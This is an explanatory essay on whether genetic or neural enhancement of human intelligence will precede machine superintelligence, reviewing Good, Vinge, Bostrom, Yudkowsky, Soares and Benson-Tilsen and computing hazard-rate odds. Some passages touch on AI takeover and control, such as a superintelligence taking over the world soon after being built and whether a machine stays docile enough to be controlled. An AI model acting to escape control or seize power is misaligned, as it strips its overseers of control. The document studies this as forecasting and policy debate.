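# Whether human intelligence enhancement and neural interfaces will come before or after machine superintelligence

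## The question and the technologies it compares

Machine superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of intellectual work. As of December 2026, nobody has demonstrated one. Human intelligence enhancement is any method that raises a living person's intelligence or results in children who are more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Writers on computing have asked since the early 1960s which will arrive first. The order matters because much more intelligent minds of either kind would probably speed up work on the other, and might decide whether that work goes ahead.

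People have defended three predictions for the years between 2010 and 2050: machine superintelligence comes first, enhanced humans come first, or the two merge so closely that the question becomes pointless. Predicting the order differs from recommending that it be changed. For example, someone can expect machines to arrive first and still want governments to slow their development so that enhancement has time to catch up.

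### The technologies

On the machine side, the usual milestone before superintelligence is human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do almost any intellectual task a capable person can. Forecasters define it differently, and their dates often differ for that reason alone. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Whole brain emulation would run a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. It doesn't fit neatly on either the human or the machine side, because the result would be a machine with a person's mind.

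Genetic enhancement acts before birth. Geneticists compare the DNA of many people and find many variants, each associated with a tiny difference in a trait. Adding up these effects for one person or embryo gives a polygenic score, a prediction of the trait. In embryo selection, parents using fertility treatment compare these scores to choose which embryo to implant, so the gain depends on how accurate the scores are and how many embryos they have. Gene editing would change variants directly. In vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory, could supply far more embryos to choose from.

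All of these methods share a maturation delay, the 15 to 25 years before a genetically enhanced child can contribute to research. A child born in early 2027 would reach that stage between 2042 and 2052. How much this delay matters depends on the hazard rate of machine superintelligence, which is the chance that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard rate were a steady 5 per cent a year, for illustration, the chance of twenty years passing without superintelligence would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it would be about 12 per cent.

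Treatments for adults would avoid that wait. Candidates include drugs, electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain, and gene therapy for brain cells. A neural interface is a device that records from or stimulates the nervous system and exchanges signals with a computer. Most present devices restore a function lost to injury or illness, such as hearing or the ability to move a cursor. This does not count as enhancement here, because it leaves patients no more intelligent than they were before the loss.

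### What an IQ score can and cannot measure

Most estimates of how much a method would help use the IQ scale. Test designers give the same problems to a large sample of people, rank the results, and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. About one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 740 above 145, and one in 2,300 above 150. "Strong enhancement" means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 points or more, which would take an average person to between 130 and 150 or higher.

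An IQ score is therefore a rank among people, not an amount like a weight. A score of 200 would correspond to one person in about 77 billion, more than nine times the number alive, so researchers cannot learn from any sample what such a person could do. A rise from 100 to 115 also need not add as much to a scientist's output as a rise from 145 to 160. IQ tests mostly leave out knowledge, persistence and good judgment about which problems to work on, which also matter to research.

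The scale works even less well for machines and for people who use them. Nobody considered a person with a doctorate and a good workstation to be a superintelligence, although the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) remarked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that such a pair could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time.

### Why sentience is a separate question

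A sentient AI is a system that has experiences, such as pleasure or suffering. High ability does not by itself show that a system is sentient, and low ability does not rule it out. A mouse can presumably suffer, though it cannot do algebra. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician Good (1962) considered the objection that machines could have no proper motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile already behaves as if it had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. The missile example is enough to separate ability from sentience, because a missile pursues its target effectively whether or not it feels anything.

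Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, again separated ability from consciousness. He defined the machine by its ability alone, then listed as further ethical problems whether it could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it once it became obsolete. Vinge combined the two when he wrote of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Only ability matters for the question of which technology comes first, so a machine that could outthink every human would count even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it felt anything.

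### Three meanings of "first"

On a loose definition that counts first use in people, enhancement has already arrived. Some paralysed patients now control computers with surgical implants, and companies sell embryo screening that includes a prediction of intelligence. But AI programs have also been in everyday use for years, so this threshold barely distinguishes the technologies. It also sets no minimum effect, so an embryo test that raised a child's expected IQ by a single point would meet it.

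A more demanding threshold is the first large effect on research, meaning that science or engineering moves noticeably faster than it would without the technology. Implants and embryo screening are far from meeting it, because few patients have implants and the children born from embryos selected by polygenic score are still very young. The case that AI has met it is much stronger, because AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics and write much of the software at the laboratories that develop them.

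The last threshold is performance beyond the best unaided humans. The performance has to be broad, since pocket calculators have outperformed people at arithmetic for decades. "Unaided" means without AI tools or implants. If the standard rose with every new tool, a machine would have to beat the best team of people and machines, which is a harder test. AI systems exceed the best unaided humans in some fields, but not yet in practically all of them. Enhanced people might never reach this threshold, even if enhancement works well, because strong enhancement gives an average person an IQ of 130 to 150, and millions of people already have IQs in that range. To go beyond the best, a method would have to give a similar gain to someone already exceptional, or a far larger gain to someone who was not.

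A large group of strongly enhanced people could transform research even if none of them outdid the best scientists alive today. Many disagreements about which technology will come first are therefore partly disagreements about what counts as arriving. Someone who hopes that enhanced researchers will solve alignment needs them to have a large effect on research before machines surpass the best humans in nearly everything. This comparison sets a different threshold for each technology, and it matters most in practice. It requires more of enhancement than first use in people, but less than surpassing the best human minds.

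### How the question arose

The early literature approached the subject through partnership between people and computers. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, noted that engines had for over a century given people far more physical power than their muscles could supply, and asked whether machines might do something similar for thought. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, turned the idea into a sequence of events.

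Licklider, a psychologist, recorded how he spent his working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, making other people's measurements comparable and plotting graphs. He thought a computer could do most of that work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" first, during which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances.

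Licklider based the length of that interim on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. If the partnership took five years to develop, that left fifteen years to use it, although he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". That range is too wide to be much of a forecast of duration, but he did predict that partnership would come before independent machines. That prediction has held up rather well, since the interim, counting from 1965, has lasted a little over sixty years.

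Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the Air Force, set out a research programme for enhancing human intelligence without changing human biology. Engelbart defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions, including solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. He sorted the means into artifacts, language, methodology and training, and proposed to improve the whole system that these form with the person who uses them. As an example, he described an architect who designs a building on a computer display, asks for views and calculations as he goes, and leaves a record that another architect can work through.

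Two of his claims bear on which technology comes first. He thought it unlikely that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness in his day. If he was right, better tools and methods could achieve a good deal before anyone needed a higher IQ. He also advised researchers to pursue the quickest gains first and use their increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones, which is why he wanted to start with computer programmers. This process is a loop of self-improvement that includes people, but it is not intelligence enhancement as defined above, because the architect is no cleverer than before once he leaves his display. People who predict a merger disagree with everyone else partly over whether this kind of help should count.

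Good described the same loop without the people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This is still the standard statement of the argument, and Chalmers's *The Singularity* opens its philosophical analysis with it.

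In his 1965 paper, Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. Much as Licklider had, he expected that until then close partnerships of people and machines would perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats. He also came close to recommending that the machine be built early, asserting in his opening sentence that human survival depends on it. He was less sure of this than the sentence suggests, because he estimated that the machine's value to the world would be enormous but admitted that he did not know whether it would be positive or negative.

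Good addressed the question of order most directly in his 1962 essay. He guessed that machines would reach the explosive stage in 1978. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving computers extremely useful for retrieving information and translating languages but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of an explosive development in science and the arts would rest with "specially bred men and women". He thought there was probably no ceiling, but added that one might last only until the bred geniuses set to work on it. This is an early form of the argument that enhanced people would bring superintelligent machines sooner. He gave no date for the geniuses. Breeding people over generations is far slower than selecting embryos, which nobody could do in 1962.

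By 1993 both of Good's dates were in trouble: 1978 had passed and the century had seven years to run. Vinge, in a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, widened the field to four routes by which technology might create greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
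- interfaces so intimate that their users may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human intellect itself.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. This window covers all four routes, so it does not predict which will come first. It is based mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which every route except the biological one largely depends on. Vinge also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. That gives a range of 2002 to 2032, almost the same as his own.

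Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He reasoned that an AI builder would first have to work out what people are and then build a machine that is all of that. His examples of amplification included teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments and direct links with the brain. He thought a link of even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, but that a high-bandwidth connection in addition to the brain's existing pathways would be vastly harder, and that simply placing a grid of receivers in an adult brain would not achieve it.

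Vinge had hoped that his survey of amplification, the easier route, would turn up some clearly safer approaches, but he reported with regret that it had not. One reader of his draft had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates a "rather sinister elite". Humans have also inherited a tendency toward deadly competition from evolution, and a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Vinge (2005) was more hopeful that amplification would let researchers keep up with events as the transition approached, but he accepted the objection about violent inheritance and proposed to reduce the danger by encouraging public research and spreading the benefits widely. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) wrote that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly, though it might proceed gradually.

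He kept to his window in the same 2010 notes, and as of December 2026 it has a little over four years left. Nothing of the kind happened before 2005, as he predicted, and his late limit looks much less rash than Good's dates did at a comparable point, given how much original intellectual work AI systems now do. His comparison of the routes looks less accurate. Networks and software have amplified what people can do, as he expected, but the brain implants of 2026 help patients recover lost abilities, and biology has yet to produce a strongly enhanced researcher. His reason for thinking AI was the harder route also turned out to be weak. Engineers built capable machines without first working out what people are, by training large artificial neural networks on examples and feedback. This is close to what Good had proposed in 1965, when he argued that a suitable network could learn the meanings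 of words much as a child does, without its designers first solving the problems of semantics.

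## The case that machines come first

The writers who have argued most fully that machines will come first accept that human enhancement is possible, but they expect it to be slow. They also expect much of the knowledge it requires to be useful to AI developers first. Vinge, by contrast, expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building a superhuman machine from nothing.

### Comparing the routes

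The best-known comparison is in *Superintelligence*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considered AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He used "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general fields, so a person could in principle qualify.

Bostrom thought biological enhancement was clearly feasible. Drugs seemed unlikely to make a healthy person dramatically more intelligent, because intelligence depends on a delicate balance that forms largely while the brain develops, but genetic selection looked more powerful. He calculated that if researchers knew the effects of all the relevant common genetic variants, choosing the best of 10 embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, the best of 100 about 18.8, and the best of 1,000 about 24.3. All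 of these gains fall short of strong enhancement. A larger gain would require iterated embryo selection, in which laboratory workers turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Bostrom estimated that this could add more than 100 points, and thought a large population of such people might together amount to a weak form of superintelligence.

He objected to the delay. He allowed five to ten years to gather the genetic data, ten years for many parents to adopt the practice, and twenty to twenty-five years for the children to begin productive work. Counting from 2014, that means between 2049 and 2059. The ten years for adoption are only needed for an effect on society as a whole, so on the same figures a small first group of enhanced researchers could start work a decade earlier. But he warned that laboratory-made eggs and sperm might take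 much longer than the genetic data, and that without them the gains would stay modest.

Bostrom thought interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence. Brain surgery is risky, improving a healthy brain is harder than treating a damaged one, and the eyes already take in data very quickly. The limit is how fast people can make sense of the data. A device that removed this limit would have to replace almost the whole brain, and anyone who could build it would already have a human-level AI, which could run on an ordinary computer without surgery. Engineers who could build a device to translate thoughts between brains would probably also understand the brain well enough to build an AI modelled on it.

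He applied the same reasoning to whole brain emulation. Even if work on emulation went quickly, he expected partial results to help someone build a brain-inspired AI before anyone had copied a complete person. His most direct argument about order is that AI developers can use an incomplete understanding of the brain, while people who want to copy or rebuild one need a nearly complete understanding. The argument doesn't apply to embryo selection, which requires only statistics linking genetic variants to a trait.

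In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom said he had no strong opinion about when machines would arrive. He cited a survey of AI researchers that gave a 50 per cent chance that, by 2050, a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He expected genetic enhancement to begin to matter at about the same time, so the dates alone gave little reason to favour either side. He wrote only that AI "might plausibly" reach true superintelligence first. Much of the evidence since then points to an earlier date for machines.

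He was more confident that smarter people would build the machines sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He asked readers to imagine AI research in a world where the average person was the equal of Alan Turing or John von Neumann, two founders of computing. If he was right, enhanced people would tend to shorten their own lead over machines. He still favoured enhancing people first, because he thought more competent people would manage the transition better.

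This claim implies that enhanced people could stay ahead only for a limited time, but it does not show that machines would arrive first. Bostrom also suggested that enhanced people might be able to build machine intelligence even if unenhanced people never could. In that case, enhancement would come first and make machine intelligence possible.

### Building a mind and upgrading one

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more general reason to expect machines first. He advised people who were nervous about AI, and hoped to make humans superintelligent before anyone built an AI, to ask whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable. Otherwise, they might become attached to an option they didn't have.

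Yudkowsky began with an extreme version of the plan, in which researchers scan a person's brain neuron by neuron, run the copy on a computer and gradually upgrade it. The computer would need far more power than the brain, because it would have to simulate every biological accident that affects thinking. The scan would most likely require machinery that works at the scale of molecules, and the same machinery might produce a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains combined. For years beforehand, researchers would have had detailed pictures of working brain circuits to study. To improve the copy, they would also have to understand how its parts produce intelligence. He concluded that anyone with this equipment and knowledge would already have more than they needed to build an AI.

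Less extreme plans face a related problem, which is that the brain did not evolve to be modified. Its parts work within narrow ranges, and he pointed out that merely changing the balance of its chemical messengers can bring on schizophrenia. He expected the risk of insanity to rise as enhancement took a brain further from the conditions in which it evolved.

Yudkowsky compared enhancing human intelligence to turning a bird into a Boeing 747. An engineer would have to enlarge the bird's design in stages, each able to survive on its own, until it was as big and fast as the airliner. The engineer would then have to make the same changes to a living bird without killing it or causing it much discomfort. Yudkowsky did not rule this out, but he said that building the 747 directly would be easier. The engineer would also still have to learn aerodynamics, because nobody can safely enlarge a wing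 without knowing why it works.

He also had practical worries. Regulators might refuse to approve experiments on people, and even a genius needs years to master a field. If a method could only raise an ordinary person's IQ to 140, rather than take a Nobel laureate beyond the human range, he wondered whether the money would be better spent on recruiting somebody who was already brilliant to work on the problem. This is a good objection to enhancing a few people modestly. It is weaker against a method that could produce thousands of brilliant people, because the existing supply is limited and many of them would rather work on something else.

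The bird comparison works best against uploading and extensive rewiring, and mostly doesn't apply to genetic selection. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes the world's population as billions of natural experiments. Researchers can find out which variants accompany high intelligence without learning how the variants work, and each variant already occurs in living people. Nobody knows how far this advantage extends, since the natural experiments don't include anyone with far more of the favourable variants than people have had so far.

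*Evolutionary optimality*, an essay on human enhancement, also challenges the general form of the argument. It grants some validity to the intuition that nature knows best, but identifies several kinds of cases where people could feasibly improve on human nature.

In the other half of Yudkowsky's comparison, engineers build the 747 because they understand flight. AI developers had no comparable theory of intelligence when they succeeded with neural networks, which he had criticized in the same chapter as opaque and hard to make safe. Machines therefore proved easier to build than his reasoning required, which supports his prediction that machines would come first but makes his worry about safety more pressing.

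He did not claim certainty. He had considered working on enhancement early in his career and chose AI mainly because he doubted that useful enhancement beyond the human range would arrive in time to affect AI. He allowed that some technique might turn out easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter, and added, "If so, I may switch jobs."

Seventeen years later, he and his co-author Nate Soares made the comparison with a horse instead of a bird. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares augmented humans with cyborg horses built from the technology of 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. They accept that someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as the fastest racing car, but argue that nobody would do it before racing cars existed, or at around the same time, even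 with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market car.

The analogy is sound when the goal is to match a machine. To keep up with a car, a cyborg horse would need parts about as good as the car's, and its builders would also have to join them to a living animal. That extra work means the horse would come later than the car. For the same reason, a person whose implant is supposed to match a superintelligence would come later than the superintelligence.

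The analogy between horses and cars proves less about enhancement in general, because it assumes that the car is nearly ready. Horse breeders with a century's head start might have achieved a good deal. The analogy also assumes that the same engineering improves both the horse and the car, which is true of implants but not of genetic selection. Finally, it measures success by speed alone, although a somewhat faster horse would have been useful to a messenger in 1880 regardless of what Ford built later.

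Horses also had no say over whether anyone manufactured cars, but people do have a say over AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this difference. They want humanity to augment people, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger without having to outthink a superintelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann might learn to notice and correct their own errors far more reliably. They predict that enhancement cannot keep up with unrestrained AI progress, and they recommend restraining that progress.

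### Arriving first and staying ahead

In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, the researcher Carl Shulman (2023) separated two predictions that writers often conflate. He expected people to get little from enhancement before AGI, and he expected any enhancement they did get to let them keep up with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months. Developers would keep improving the machine half of any partnership while the human half stayed much the same, until the partnership was in effect an AI system. The second prediction could be right even if the first is wrong. For example, enhanced people might arrive ten years before AGI and still fall behind within a year of its arrival.

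The speed of experiment mainly affects which technology arrives first. An AI developer can change a program, test it and undo the change, often within days. Someone who enhances an embryo must wait about twenty years to see what the adult can do. A reader quoted in *SRG 4*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, rewrote Good's argument about the intelligence explosion with "person" in place of "machine". The argument still works fairly well, but each round would take a generation. Iterated embryo selection could fit ten or more generations of selection into a few years, but nobody could test the intermediate generations, because they would never be born. Slow experiments would also hold enhancement back after it arrived, so they affect which technology leads later as well.

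Copying matters mostly for whether machines or enhanced humans end up ahead, since it doesn't help anyone build the first capable machine. Once that machine exists, its owners can run as many copies as they have hardware for. Bostrom imagined a billion copies pooling everything they had learned in the previous hour. Every enhanced child has to grow up and learn from the start. Copying does affect which arrives first if arrival means having a large effect on research, because one machine as good as a top scientist could soon become thousands, whereas a group of ten enhanced scientists would take a long time to grow.

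Electronic hardware has much higher physical limits than the brain. Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of his day ran at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and light travels at 300 million. If signals must cross a brain and return within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain can be no larger than 0.11 cubic metres, about the volume of a ball 60 centimetres across, while an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet. These figures are good evidence that machines could eventually go much further than any biological brain, but they do not show which technology will first surpass the best living humans.

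Whether machines can become much more intelligent than people is disputed. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that AI might be held back by the same growing complexity that limits human intelligence. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. If such a limit exists, machines might end up about as clever as people but with faster access to knowledge.

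Medical regulation mainly affects when enhancement arrives. Bostrom estimated that a treatment normally takes at least ten years to get from a laboratory demonstration to the clinic, because researchers must first study its safety. Simple embryo selection could avoid most of this delay, since doctors already create several embryos and choose one during IVF. Some countries might forbid selection for intelligence, while others might encourage it. Regulation is the least permanent of the obstacles because governments can change it, whereas they can't shorten the time a child takes to grow up.

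Money also mainly affects when each technology arrives, and it favours machines partly because they bring in returns sooner. A company can sell an AI system that is useful but far from superintelligent, and spend the revenue on the next one. Parents who pay for embryo selection wait decades to see its effect on their child's career. Bostrom expected few parents to use it at first, although competition between families and between countries might later speed its spread. Genetic enhancement does benefit from money spent for other reasons, because medical researchers and animal breeders also want cheap sequencing and better control of genes. More spending may not speed progress much, however. Brundage reported that the researcher Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between a technology's funding and how fast it then improved.

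### If AI progress stalls or governments stop it

The main defenders of the case for machines first make it conditional on continued progress. AI might stop improving because researchers hit something like Bengio's wall or governments halt the work, but that would not refute their case. Bostrom assumed in The Conversation that scientific and technological progress would continue, and wrote in his book that enhanced generations would play a growing role if machine intelligence were delayed past the middle of the century. Shulman likewise thought genetic engineering was relevant only to bets on AI taking a long time.

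A slowdown could also come after human-level AI. Bostrom thought it possible but improbable that going from there to superintelligence would take decades. If it did, children enhanced early on could grow up and start work before superintelligence arrived. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage also quoted, doubted that any single project could improve its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world. His doubt counts against a sudden takeover by one AI, but not against machines improving faster than people.

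The condition makes a large difference to the overall odds. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance of a stall or halt long enough for enhancement to catch up, and that machines come first 95 per cent of the time without such a delay and 40 per cent of the time with one. The overall chance of machines coming first is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 79 per cent. If the chance of a long delay is 70 per cent instead, the overall chance falls to about 57 per cent. Two people who agree with everything Bostrom wrote about brains and computers can therefore still disagree considerably about the order, because they expect different chances of a long delay.

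Yudkowsky has changed his mind about a halt. In 2008 he thought that deliberately stopping AI research would help in only a small range of cases and be irrelevant or harmful in many others, and he dismissed any strategy that needed everyone in the world to cooperate. By 2025 he and Soares were calling for a halt, and they wrote that augmentation was "no substitute" for one.

A halt would have to last a long time to change the order. If it began in early 2027 and lasted ten years, a child born at its start would be only ten when it ended and, by Bostrom's figures, still ten to fifteen years from productive work. The halt would also have to cover the time scientists need to develop strong genetic enhancement, which no clinic can yet offer. It could be much shorter if a treatment worked on adults, because the first patients could already be trained scientists.

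## The case that enhancement can still come first, or should be made to

People who hope that human enhancement will come before machine superintelligence make two different claims. The first is that it may well do so, and the second is that governments should halt work on the most capable AI systems so that it does. Someone could accept the first claim and still oppose a halt, for example because they expect AI to progress slowly anyway.

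### Whether it is too late to start

The fullest argument for starting now comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that he was not smart enough to work out how to keep AI from destroying humanity, and he doubts that anyone alive is. He later co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic enhancement. He also wants AGI development to stop, as he said in the Doom Debates podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025).

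Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) answers the objection that AGI is coming too soon for genetic enhancement to matter. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that can reason through new problems and has software's advantages in improving itself, so it would probably take over the world soon after being built. This is closer to machine superintelligence than to most definitions of human-level AI.

He concedes that if AGI comes within 15 years, genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless", because the children would still be growing up or would barely have started work. But he argues that nobody should be very confident AGI will come that soon, and gives a probability above 80 per cent as an example of too much confidence. His main reason is that he thinks current AI systems got most of their abilities by copying human work, though one reader thought recent progress had undermined this view.

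His other reply is for people who do expect AGI soon. Suppose that AGI, until it arrives, has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and that at some future date enhanced people make the world safe from it. The chance of reaching year 40 without AGI is 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9 per cent, and the chance of reaching year 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 per cent. If extra work on enhancement brought the date of safety forward from year 50 to year 40, the risk of catastrophe would fall by about 5 percentage points, which is the chance that AGI would have arrived during those ten years.

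At a hazard of 10 per cent a year, which he calls extremely aggressive, the same speed-up is worth about 1 percentage point. If we extend his calculation to 20 per cent a year, the benefit falls to about 0.01 points, or roughly one chance in 8,400.

| Yearly hazard | AGI more likely than not within | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
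| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 4 years | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

A steady 10 per cent annual chance of AGI implies a 79 per cent chance within 15 years, almost exactly the level of confidence that Benson-Tilsen considers unreasonable. His calculation therefore gives people a reason to support genetic enhancement if their confidence is no higher than about that level, but hardly any reason if it is much higher.

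The sum also measures the value of hurrying, which is different from the chance that enhancement comes first. At a hazard of 5 per cent, the chance that AGI arrives before year 40 (2066) is still about seven in eight. The hazard would have to be no higher than about 1.7 per cent to give an even chance of reaching that year without AGI. If enhanced researchers were ready by the end of 2050, their chance of coming before AGI would be 29 per cent at a hazard of 5 per cent, and 8 per cent at a hazard of 10 per cent. Someone can therefore agree with Benson-Tilsen that the work is worthwhile and still expect AGI to come first.

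### What the sum assumes

A constant hazard is a simplification that can overstate or understate the value of a speed-up. If most of the danger falls in the next ten years, a speed-up in year 40 is worth less than the table indicates, because the world is less likely to get that far. But uncertainty about the rate helps his case. Suppose someone thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 2 per cent. They should think AGI is more likely than not within about nine years. The speed-up would still be worth about 4 points to them, almost all of it because the rate might be 2 per cent. At a steady rate of 11 per cent, the average of the two, it would be worth less than 1 point.

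The sum also assumes that AGI would certainly be catastrophic and that enhanced people would certainly prevent the catastrophe. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is extremely hard. He hopes that enhanced people would solve it, keep a stronger ban in force or find some other way out, but he doesn't claim to know that they would. If AGI were catastrophic only half the time, and enhancement removed the danger only half the time, the 5 points would shrink to about 1.3. In *New cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he gave a similar estimate of about a percentage point and admitted that some assumptions in his more detailed model were "rather questionable".

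Even one percentage point would matter a great deal if the catastrophe were human extinction. It is harder to say whether the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen sees few ways to avert catastrophe if AGI arrives in five years and alignment is hard, so he would rather prepare for futures in which people have time to do something useful. A curator at LessWrong, where he published the *FAQ*, expected AGI sooner than he did but thought this argument should persuade even people who were fairly confident of an early date, except those who think people today can still do something meaningful about very early AGI. For someone who believes that ordinary alignment research has a good chance of working within five years, Benson-Tilsen's reasoning favors preparing for early AGI instead, because effort would count most there.

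### The wait for the first researchers

A reader of *New cause area* objected that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen answered that 15 to 20 years might be a better estimate, because he thought von Neumann began making significant contributions to mathematics at around 20.

Those few years make a noticeable difference. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived falls from 46 per cent after 15 years to 28 per cent after 25. But von Neumann was exceptional even among great mathematicians, and one brilliant 20-year-old is far from enough to have a large effect on research. The count also starts only when the first strongly enhanced children are born. Benson-Tilsen's own illustration puts success 40 or 50 years away, which allows time for the technology to mature, many parents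 to use it and their children to do the work.

The reader also thought that the 40-year sum was a much weaker argument if AGI was near. Benson-Tilsen largely agreed for the case where AGI does arrive within 15 years, but said that believing an early arrival is likely is different. Somebody who thinks AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years still leaves a 20 per cent chance that enhanced children will grow up in time.

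Enhancing adults instead would avoid the wait. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen calls this logic "valid and compelling" and says he would work on adults if he thought strong enhancement of them was possible within a couple of decades. He expects it to take longer, because researchers don't yet know what to change in an adult brain and would have to find out by trial. Each trial might take a year to show whether a volunteer had become more intelligent, and would yield a single data point. The volunteer's scores might also rise just from practice at the tests. Geneticists can skip most of this, because they can already get the data from living people.

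He would probably drop his own project to join an adult enhancement effort as large as the Manhattan Project, because it could run many experiments at once. Without one, he expects a long series of experiments run one at a time. He says he "could easily be wrong", and he supports research on adult methods. His argument is stronger evidence that adult enhancement has no clear path at present than that it will be slower than genetic enhancement, because a single unexpected success in adults could make it the faster method.

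### Halting AI first

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making time for enhancement by having governments shut down frontier AI development everywhere. Biotechnologists would then raise the intelligence of many researchers, who would have years or decades to work on alignment before anyone built a superintelligence. The shutdown need not cover every kind of AI, because they think systems carefully targeted at biotechnology might speed up the enhancement.

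Yudkowsky and Soares say that this enhancement plan cannot run alongside AI development. In the most favourable case they consider, AI systems less capable than people help to invent a medical treatment that takes researchers well past Einstein's level. Those researchers would still have to solve alignment, then design and build a safe superintelligence, while competitors hurried to build an unsafe one. The two think the researchers would probably fail, because greater intelligence might make the problem solvable without making it quick to solve. A company that ignored the problem would have less to do and would finish sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares say enhancement is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, if the next basic advance in AI comes then.

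Some of their other conditions would also take time, so they don't suit an emergency programme. They want to increase people's intelligence only slowly, to start with people who are visibly altruistic, and to put those people in a well-designed institution to keep them from seizing power.

Their reasoning depends on alignment taking even exceptional minds many years. If it took them only a few months, enhanced researchers might succeed during a race. But if alignment were that easy, today's researchers might also manage it, which would weaken the case for enhancing anyone. The plan makes most sense if alignment is too hard for present researchers but within reach of somewhat better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this is true, though nobody can reliably measure how hard the problem is.

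They are much surer about the halt than about what should follow it. They write that it remains "very uncertain" whether enhancement would work out as they hope, but present it as the most promising of several possible paths that do not rely on AI. On their account enhancement depends on the halt, but they invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway and argue about the rest afterwards.

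Benson-Tilsen discusses the same plan in the *FAQ*, where he calls a pause or ban a top priority and then asks what people should do with the time. He compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, which helps in the long run only if someone is also fixing the leak. If enhancement were the only lasting solution, he argues, achieving it a year sooner would be as valuable as extending the pause by a year.

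The hazard sum gives an idea of how long a halt would need to last. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe in year 40, and a halt cuts the yearly hazard from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, rather than to zero, because some countries or companies might cheat. If the halt lasts all 40 years, the chance of getting there without AGI rises from 13 per cent to 67 per cent, a gain about ten times as large as that from speeding up enhancement by a decade. If the halt lasts only ten years and the hazard then returns to 5 per cent, the chance rises to 19 per cent.

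Some proposed delays to AI would be much too short for the genetic route. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, when a child born in early 2027 would be 13. That delay could still be useful for alignment research.

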